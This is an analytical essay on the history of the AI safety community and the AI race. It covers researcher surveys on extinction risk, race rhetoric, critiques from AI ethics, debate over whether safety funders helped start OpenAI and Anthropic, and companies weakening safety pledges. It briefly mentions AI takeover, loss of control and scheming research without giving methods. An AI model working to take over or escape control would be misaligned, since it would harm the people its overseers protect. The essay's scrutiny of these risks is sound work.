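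David Krueger, who was starting a doctorate in machine learning, saw how little difference such opinions made. In his recollection, researchers around him dismissed Russell as a man of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. By 2016 they had become more polite. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say it was cool and describe their own research. If he asked whether they were worried, they said they didn't really know and mostly thought about their own subject. He felt they were treating him like a cult member, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his strange beliefs. This is one committed person's memory, but it fits the survey, since a researcher could think extinction had a one in twenty chance and still not regard it as part of the job.

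### How the forecasts fared

Two later surveys put nearly the same questions to researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the results:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even chance that machines do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
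| Wanted more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years over the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share of researchers who called Russell's problem very important, or among the most important in the field, rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 54 per cent in 2023. Even then, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

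Researchers made some large errors in forecasting AI progress. In 2016 they expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, and about 43 years to routinely prove theorems worth publishing in top journals. By late 2026, AI systems were answering questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. But they also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, and a year after that date later researchers still listed it as a future task.

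This progress has made Ng's guess of hundreds or thousands of years outdated. He was right that people learn from far less data than machines do, but developers got much further than he expected without closing that gap. Etzioni's 25-year horizon, which runs to 2041, also looks like a poor reason to have waited. Whether superintelligence would be dangerous is a separate question, and the median researcher's view on it hardly changed in seven years.

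### Talking about a race

In 2017 national leaders began to describe AI as a contest between countries. In March the French president, François Hollande, said that the nations that mastered AI would be "the powers of tomorrow", according to Ifri's *Artificial Intelligence, The New Chess Piece Of Geopolitics*. That year China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, under a plan to build "China's first-mover advantage". In early September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), his remark brought AI to the forefront of international politics.

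Putin sounded less aggressive in context. He said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and that Russia would share its know-how as it shared its nuclear technology, according to Fortune (2017). OpenAI's founders had made much the same argument about Google. Musk, who had signed the Asilomar principle on avoiding races that January, responded to the headline. He tweeted that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, and that an AI might start it by deciding on a pre-emptive strike, according to The Moscow Times (2017).

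About ten weeks later, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finished a paper on the danger of such talk. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER and Cave ran the neighbouring Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, so this criticism came from inside the safety community. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished between the risks of race rhetoric, of an actual race and of somebody winning it.

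Race rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. It presents AI as a contest with one winner, which makes other countries look like enemies and careful public debate look like a delay. It can also persuade people to start racing, since a race dynamic in Bostrom's sense needs only the fear of being overtaken, which a speech can create.

An actual race adds pressure to cut corners on safety, as the 2013 race model describes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that developers might also skimp on governance, and that a race could increase the risk of conflict between states. Winning the race would be dangerous too, even if the winner's AI worked perfectly, because it would concentrate power in the hands of whoever held the technology.

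The paper shared the best paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. The Partnership on AI sponsored the prize, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award*.

Changing the vocabulary does little if the competition is real, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes. Research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people, and China had announced its ambitions. Someone who wants rivals to cooperate also has to explain what they are competing over. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for descriptions that encourage collaboration. In *AGI*, the slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) described many competitions, for talent, markets and military uses, whose leaders change. This description is more accurate than that of a single race, and it removes the idea that second place is worthless. It is less convincing to anyone who expects the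 first AGI to determine everything else.

People can object to race talk without believing in superintelligence. A *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, said there was no need to fear a robot uprising, but argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would push everyone to rush unsafe systems into use. Chatham House (2023) complained that the idea of a race makes it hard to judge countries by other standards, such as the rule of law, a free press or economic equality. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) analysed talk of an arms race with China as anti-Chinese racial rhetoric.

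Companies' heavy use of race language is the clearest sign that it matters. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, the largest American technology companies promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared this kind of use, but it doesn't show how much racing would have happened without the race talk, since governments and companies also had military and commercial reasons to compete.

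### Harms that had already begun

Kate Crawford, who later spoke on law at Asilomar, argued in *The New York Times* in June 2016 that worry about superintelligence distracted people from software that already discriminated by race or sex. Her argument became standard in AI ethics, a field that studies discrimination, surveillance, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions, mostly in systems already in use.

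In a 2023 sociological account of the AI safety community, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues found that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforced one another. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, summarises their picture of an insular "epistemic community" that grew up mainly outside universities, with common moral commitments, methods and terms, and overlapping sources of funding. Ahmed and colleagues also observed that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it.

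One worry about AI safety research is that the same small circle may propose the ideas, fund them and judge them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives this some support. None of the ten alignment papers it examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. One person coded the papers, so the evidence is only tentative.

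In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced the group's ideas to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argued that the vision of superintelligence relies on the eugenicists' notion of intelligence, and that the promised paradise leaves out marginalised people.

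This history is largely right about the social connections. The Extropians list, the Singularity Summits and the early donors did link most of these movements. But where an idea came from doesn't determine whether people could control a superintelligent machine, and the worry also has other sources. Dafoe and Russell named Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky among those who had raised it. The history is more useful for explaining which harms the community was slow to notice.

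Some well-known replies to the ethicists were weak. Silva quotes Max Tegmark as saying in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it settles priorities only if extinction is close to certain. The median researcher puts the chance at 5 per cent, which leaves a 95 per cent chance that discrimination and surveillance will go on mattering a great deal. Krueger replies more convincingly that the two fields need not compete at all. In 2015 the budgets of MIRI and FHI were far too small to deprive anyone else of research money. The critics had a stronger case about newspaper space and executives' attention, which were scarcer.

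Silva's own figures can be used to partly test whether safety research crowded out ethics research in later years. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 (4.6 per cent) to 1,213 (6.0 per cent), though ethics lost ground at the main technical conferences.

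The papers' content is better evidence for the critics. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Part of this gap exists because Silva's definitions normally count work on social bias as ethics. That doesn't explain why most leading companies' safety frameworks have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions.

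Silva also found that only 28 of the safety papers covered scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or keeping control of untrustworthy systems. Most of the rest were about how models work inside, training them to behave or trying to make them misbehave. Much catastrophic-risk research appears outside these conferences, so 28 is an undercount, but the published work focuses less on catastrophe than the field's critics or founders might suggest.

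Bo and colleagues cite a study that found four patterns in relations between the two fields: open confrontation, mutual avoidance, peaceful separation and deliberate attempts at bridging. In their own survey of 93 researchers, most recruited through a conference that welcomes both fields, respondents broadly agreed that the field needed more evidence about how AI affects people. Technical researchers placed less value on studies involving human subjects and worked less often with other disciplines. Many technically minded interviewees nevertheless criticised their own colleagues' habit of reducing harm to a single score. Bo and colleagues also report that AI safety researchers have responded to critics of their field by taking up work on governance and on how whole systems fail, including the people and organisations around the model.

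## Did the people who warned of a race help to start it?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that talk of a race could start one. Some members of the safety community think its own people helped start the race by funding AGI companies, telling the world how powerful AGI would be, and founding new laboratories because they distrusted the old ones.

The accusation is partly that these people made powerful AI arrive sooner, which left less time for safety research, and partly that they put more developers near the front, which usually makes teams less careful in the 2013 race model. Either claim could be true without the other. A laboratory that only copied its rivals would add to the competition without speeding up research much, while a lone laboratory with a huge budget could speed up research without adding much competition.

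It is also easier to show that people took part in something than that they changed it. A donor who funds a company that ten other investors wanted to fund has helped it, but the company would have existed anyway. Judging the accusation therefore means guessing what would have happened without the people accused, and the answer differs a good deal between DeepMind in 2010 and Anthropic in 2021.

### Yudkowsky's charge and Musk's admission

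Yudkowsky made the harshest version of the accusation. In a 2021 Twitter thread about the social status of billionaires, he wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and ruined a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He added that nobody involved had done anything else as important in their lives.

Members of LessWrong then tried to work out what damage he had in mind. One of them thought OpenAI had made people expect AI researchers to publish everything, so a laboratory that wanted to keep a dangerous discovery secret would face pressure from its own staff and from outsiders. In this member's view, OpenAI had also made coordination harder by becoming a second leading AGI laboratory, and its published work on large language models had shown other companies what to build and that it could be profitable.

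The same person conceded that more laboratories would probably have appeared eventually, and that things would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. On this view, the harm came from having a second laboratory, whichever it was.

Musk came close to agreeing in July 2026. In an interview with The Economist's editor-in-chief, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight when Google had "more or less a monopoly on AI". He said Anthropic had then spun out of OpenAI and become the leader, and that the result was "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention."

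This has some value as evidence because it does Musk no credit. But he immediately added that all roads seemed to lead to faster AI, and that he could either be sad about it or "join the club". If that is true, his own choices can't have made much difference. Fatalism also suits him now that he runs an AI company. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

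Less famous members of the community have similar doubts. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI in 2024, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Daniel Filan, one of the experts, said that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Adam Gleave said of the community's whole record that "it quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

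Five of the 17 interviewees made the charge, so it had spread well beyond Yudkowsky's circle. That share is not an estimate of how common the view was in the field, because the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion. The other 12 did not necessarily disagree, since the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. Nobody from MIRI was available, which probably lowered the count, since Yudkowsky, its founder, is the harshest critic of OpenAI.

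### How much cooperation there was to ruin

Most of the evidence for cooperation comes from the first eight months of 2015. DeepMind's founders helped organise the Puerto Rico conference and signed the open letter, and Musk hosted DeepMind's ethics board in August. An optimist could have imagined that the other people worried about AI would let one careful project go first and advise it from outside.

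OpenAI's launch ended that hope of cooperation because Musk and Hoffman, two of the ethics board's guests, backed it. But cooperation was already weak. In May 2015 Altman proposed a rival to Google, and Musk agreed to his plan before the ethics board met. Most of the other large technology companies had not been at the Puerto Rico conference. Some kinds of cooperation also grew after the launch. The Partnership on AI began nine months later, and six people from OpenAI came to the Asilomar conference in 2017. Like whatever understanding existed in 2015, these arrangements were loose and committed nobody to very much.

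One reader on LessWrong doubted that cooperation would have lasted even without OpenAI, because AI was cheap to develop, moved quickly and offered an enormous strategic advantage. The first reason no longer holds, since leading developers now spend billions, but the other two are still good. Another reader defended OpenAI's habit of publishing, arguing that companies have less reason to rush when they can see one another's work, and that the United States and Russia relied on inspections when they reduced their nuclear arsenals. But rivals can show each other their work without publishing it.

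Without OpenAI, DeepMind would probably have kept a clearer lead for some years over other laboratories openly aiming at AGI. But DeepMind was part of Google, where Page and Schmidt thought the safety worries were overblown. A longer lead would have helped only if Google had let DeepMind use it to be careful.

Notes from the closed panels in Puerto Rico, minutes of the ethics board's only meeting and Hassabis's correspondence with Musk could settle much of this. If anyone had discussed letting a single project go first, or agreed to share safety work, it ought to appear in one of those records. Evidence of either would make Yudkowsky's claim much stronger.

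### Money and introductions

The community's help probably mattered most for DeepMind, although the investment was tiny. Hassabis gave up half the company for Thiel's money because nobody else would invest. Thiel invested after an introduction by Yudkowsky, who therefore played a part in the race he complains about.

Hassabis and Legg might still have found another backer within two or three years. By the end of 2012, Google had won the auction for Hinton and his students, and investors had begun to notice deep learning. A DeepMind founded in 2013 would have had less time to build the team that Google bought in 2014, and Google might have hired its founders for its own laboratory instead. Altman and Musk would then have had one less reason to start OpenAI, though they also distrusted Google for other reasons. Thiel's records and the replies of the investors who turned Hassabis down would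 show how close DeepMind came to having no money.

The best-documented payment came later, in March 2017, when the Open Philanthropy Project recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and that Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a broader partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

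At $10 million a year, the money was a large sum for the field, about ten times the annual budget of MIRI or FHI in 2015. The full amount was nearly four-fifths of the $38 million that Musk gave OpenAI altogether.

Open Philanthropy said it made the grant more for the partnership with OpenAI than for what OpenAI would do with the money. It thought AI that could transform the world might arrive within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then matter far more than groups working only on risk. A seat on the board would let Karnofsky encourage alignment research and careful thinking about policy. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI widely, but believed OpenAI had since changed its mind. Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether its money might speed up AI or make other laboratories hurry.

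Open Philanthropy disclosed some close personal ties. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some of the people best placed to warn Open Philanthropy about OpenAI were therefore OpenAI employees, though this doesn't show that the grant was a mistake.

The grant drew criticism at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained validation from having a leading safety funder publicly treat it as a safety project. Years later, a defender of the grant on an effective altruist forum also thought the endorsement mattered more than the money. It had encouraged effective altruists to take jobs at OpenAI, and he guessed that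 such people had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. He still thought the grant was good because it gave safety-minded people influence there.

Karnofsky defended it on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things, and that without it some other company would probably be doing similar work with less interest in the risks. He called the question "highly debatable".

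Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, reviewed the messages from the time and discussed them with Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at effectively zero, which is fair, because it had already been operating for more than a year. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have gone to investors sooner, or its other donors would have given more. The grant might therefore have delayed OpenAI's shift toward seeking profit, and Moskovitz hoped that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating".

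A critic answered him with a thought experiment in which each of OpenAI's experiments cost $1 million and had a 1 per cent chance of producing something impressive enough to attract a giant investor. With $100 million from other donors, OpenAI would have had a 63 per cent chance of at least one such success. The $30 million grant would have raised that to 73 per cent. On these invented numbers, the grant would have mattered only if nobody else would have supplied the money.

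Moskovitz thought the analogy was weak. He had served on the board of the AGI start-up Vicarious and had seen investors pay for a good story and a few modest milestones. He thought that OpenAI with less money would still have raised funds, but at a lower valuation. That is probably right for a laboratory with such famous staff, and Microsoft's later $13 billion makes it hard to believe that the company's success depended on $30 million.

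The board seat is harder to assess. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance in the board's discussions, but that it is difficult to prove what any one director changes. Karnofsky left in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst whom he had recommended, joined the board. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within days and she lost her seat, which ended whatever influence the grant had gained on the board.

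Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly after three years, by asking whether the partnership had led to concrete changes at OpenAI. Those reviews would be the best evidence of what the board seat achieved. OpenAI's accounts for 2017 to 2019 would show whether it was short of money, and letters from other donors would show whether they were ready to replace the $30 million.

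### Publicity

Most readers of *Superintelligence* did not found AI companies, but only a few would have to do so to help start a race. In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger said the community had not thought enough about this possibility, though he did not say Nielsen was right.

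A warning about superintelligence can easily be taken as a reason to build it, because a writer who says that the first superintelligence may decide the future also implies that whoever builds it will be extraordinarily important. Altman praised Bostrom's book and within months was proposing a Manhattan Project for AI. In his emails to Musk, he didn't say that the book gave him the idea. The reason he gave was that somebody other than Google should get there first. But without the book or the discussion around it, he might have seen Google's lead as an ordinary commercial matter.

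According to Ajeya Cotra, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, MIRI kept research secret partly because it feared encouraging more investment in AGI. She thought MIRI was too secretive, because research that outsiders never see gets little criticism. Gleave counted hype among the community's big mistakes, but he also wanted many groups to be less secretive.

The overlap between the people who feared AGI and the people who tried to build it has another explanation, which weakens both this argument and Filan's comparison with oil companies. In 2010 hardly anyone thought AGI was possible within their lifetime. Those who did were more likely both to want to build it and to fear it, so the two groups would have overlapped even if no one had published a warning. Legg was already determined to build AGI when he met Hassabis at a lecture on safety. The oil industry is different because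 many people want to sell oil without ever thinking about the climate.

Large companies were already interested in deep learning before *Superintelligence* was published. Google bought Hinton's company about a year and a half before the book came out, and DeepMind about six months before. The later surge of investment followed ChatGPT, a product that millions of people could try. The warnings therefore most plausibly influenced a small number of rich or unusually ambitious people in their decision to aim at AGI in particular. That could still have mattered a great deal, because those people founded OpenAI.

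Private letters and diaries from before 2015 would help more than public interviews, in which founders have reason to sound far-sighted. Someone could also ask the first hundred or so employees of DeepMind and OpenAI what they had read and what job they would otherwise have taken. Publicity would look important if most had come from the Singularity Summits or LessWrong, but not if most had come from university laboratories and would otherwise have gone to Google Brain.

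The same publicity might have done more good with a different audience. Three of the experts in the FAR AI interviews thought the community had underestimated what public opinion and legislation could achieve. In the community's defence, people in 2015 mostly expected AGI to come from clever algorithms, which governments can hardly control. It became clear only later how much depended on huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to count.

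### Laboratories founded to be safer

OpenAI was meant to be a more responsible alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic a more responsible alternative to OpenAI. In his interview with Mounk, Mallaby called the founding of OpenAI "a competitive safety thing" and noted that Musk had been warning about AI for a decade before he started xAI. Each founder may have been right to distrust the previous company, but each responded to the disagreement about safety by starting another company, which added a competitor.

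Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough. By then they had already done much to advance AI. Dario Amodei had helped lead work on OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly for safety research. He wanted a model good enough at conversation that people could teach it about human values by giving it feedback. He also wanted OpenAI to build larger models quickly but delay releasing them, so that it would have time to make them safe before competitors caught up.

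This was close to what supporters of a single careful project had recommended, and it went wrong in a way they might have foreseen. In January 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan and others published evidence that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. A few months later, they and their colleagues described GPT-3, ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind. Competitors could read both papers and see roughly what to do next.

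The tenfold jump gives a rough idea of how far ahead of the field OpenAI was. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes a little over a year and a half. If other developers had continued at the usual pace, they would have reached a model like GPT-3 by about the start of 2022. But OpenAI's own spending contributed to that growth, so the true gap could easily be longer.

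Google's behaviour is good evidence that OpenAI sped up the race. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, and Google had much more money than OpenAI. Yet Google did not reorganise its AI laboratories around the technology until OpenAI had shown with ChatGPT that the product would sell. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI's safety-minded staff sped up the race, since Sutskever, Altman and Brockman wanted to scale up too.

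Safety research also made AI products better. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others, including researchers at DeepMind, published a method for training an AI system by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. OpenAI later used this approach to turn a language model into a helpful chatbot. Customers want polite, obedient models, so other companies would surely have looked for a way to make them, but they might have taken longer to find one that worked so well.

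Some people doubt that the earlier start was harmful. Jamie Bernardi, one of the FAR AI interviewees, thought OpenAI might have been good overall, because ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and made governments pay attention. Someone on LessWrong argued that GPT-3 gave everyone an earlier warning because it came from OpenAI, which had fewer resources. If DeepMind had been the first to discover what large language models could do, it had enough computing power that it might have built something dangerous very soon afterwards. These are reasonable arguments for showing people what AI can do, but weaker arguments for publishing how to do it.

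OpenAI also employed many safety researchers, including Christiano and Olah. A critic on LessWrong pointed out that they could probably have found jobs at DeepMind, so not all their work can be counted as a benefit of OpenAI's existence. But a second employer gave them somewhere to go if they disagreed with the first, and more than one set of advanced models to study. Three of the FAR AI interviewees, though, thought the community had grown too cosy with the companies, whose employees have a financial interest in success and may be contractually unable to criticise a former employer.

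By 2021 a well-known group of AI researchers no longer needed the safety community's money. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to effective altruist causes, later bought $500 million of non-voting shares through his cryptocurrency company, FTX. Tallinn has said that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the first round from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price, but that they preferred investors who would not push them towards profit. He spends much of what he earns from such investments on AI safety. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest, partly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans.

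Tallinn's defence is probably accurate about his own money, but other investors could make the same defence. Suppose three others would each have been willing to replace him with a probability of one half. If he alone refused, the company would go without the money only one time in eight. If all four refused, it would always go without. Each investor could truthfully say that their own decision hardly mattered, even though together they determined whether the company got the money. In 2014, Bostrom described inventors reasoning the same way. Tallinn accepts that the criticism is fair when applied to a general policy of investing in AI companies, but he doubts that the world would be better if he had refused.

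A stronger argument for Anthropic is that its founders would have gone on building advanced AI somewhere. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or kept losing the same arguments. If they had gone to Google, it would have been stronger and had one fewer competitor. It is harder to argue that a company could keep up with the leaders without pushing them to go faster. Musk, a competitor, says that Anthropic now leads.

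Google's internal budget requests for language models from 2019 to 2022 would show whether it was already planning to spend heavily before ChatGPT. The Anthropic founders' resignation letters would show what they had asked OpenAI to change. Other investors' offers would show whether Tallinn's money was as replaceable as he thinks. A court has made OpenAI's founders hand over their emails from 2015 to 2018, but few comparable records are public for the years when GPT-3 was developed and Anthropic was founded.

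## Has competition lowered safety standards as predicted?

Whoever started the race, the people who warned of it also predicted what it would do to safety. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check three predictions that follow from the work of Shulman, Bostrom and the 2013 race model:

- Developers will test their systems less before releasing them.
- Developers will weaken their safety promises when rivals advance.
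- The danger will grow as more developers get close to the front.

A change in the predicted direction doesn't prove that competition caused it. A company may test less because its tests have become faster, or drop a promise because the promise was badly designed. It may also do either to save money, as a company with no rivals might.

### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper had eight sources familiar with the matter. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes had less than a week for newer models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a person who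 was testing the newer models at the time and called this "reckless".

Better tools could explain part of the change. That same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it follows when a model might be capable of severe harm. The new version included automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automated tests take less time, especially on a model that differs little from the last one. But faster tools don't explain the less thorough testing and fewer resources that the Financial Times's sources also described.

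The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the Preparedness Framework can't be used to confirm the figures because it doesn't record how long OpenAI tested each model. The link to competition is also partly an inference from timing. OpenAI was hurrying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, but it had also become a $300 billion company with many more products to release. The newspaper's report is good evidence that testing got shorter, reasonable evidence that it got worse, and weaker evidence that competition was the reason.

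### Permission to follow a rival down

The revised framework contains a more direct sign of competitive pressure. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

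The reasoning is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to give the same help. This is sound for a single decision, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival's rate 4, the last condition allows OpenAI to go down to 5. If the rival then falls to 2, OpenAI may go down to 3. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition is met.

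The clause permits weaker safeguards but doesn't show that OpenAI has adopted any. When OpenAI described its safeguards in August 2026, it mentioned no such adjustment and had made several of them stricter. The 2025 revision also loosened the rules in ways not obviously connected to rivals. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

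### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks that specified the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' abilities outran its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called the revision the policy's most significant to date.

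Anthropic (2026) said that parts of its old policy had not worked. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

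Those explanations mostly concern error and better knowledge, but Anthropic also gave competition as a reason. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a statement in which Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

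Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what rivals might do, before a pause had caused it to fall behind. Bostrom's definition of a race dynamic required only the fear of being overtaken, and this is one of the clearest examples.

The policy has had nine versions in less than three years, and its changelog gives Anthropic's reasons for earlier and later changes too. These are some of the changes that reduced what Anthropic had to do:

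| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The longest interval between full assessments rose from three months to six | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
| March 2025 | Anthropic stopped promising to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Capabilities don't fall neatly into levels |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk |
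| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped the promise to pause | Unclear tests, slow governments and competitors |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Some information is too sensitive |

Only the February 2026 entry mentions competitors. The stated reasons aren't conclusive, because a company has an incentive to describe a concession to commercial pressure as a technical improvement. The May 2025 change looks especially convenient because Anthropic began applying that safety level the same month. But Anthropic may have wanted to avoid expensive security work, which would explain the timing just as well as competition.

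Anthropic also added a requirement to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with review by outside experts in some circumstances. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but thought it better to do so openly than to break them silently later. A less forgiving participant in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the old promise as depending on what other companies did. Anthropic's current policy describes that promise in much the same way.

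Some of the new commitments do depend on other companies. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead.
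- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

The commitment about having a lead closely resembles the 2013 model with public information, where the leader takes every precaution only when its lead is large enough. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the case the early writers feared most. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this leaves the decision to its managers at a time when they would have the most to lose by stopping.

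Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified levels of danger. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They also noted that between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Competition for contracts probably contributed to that reversal, but so did government pressure, which a monopolist would also have faced.

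### Ratings of the developers

The reviewers form an independent panel that grades companies on risk assessment, governance and other practices for the AI Safety Index. The index is partly meant to change those practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that competition may reward profit over safety, and that public comparison should pressure companies to improve. The scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

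| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |

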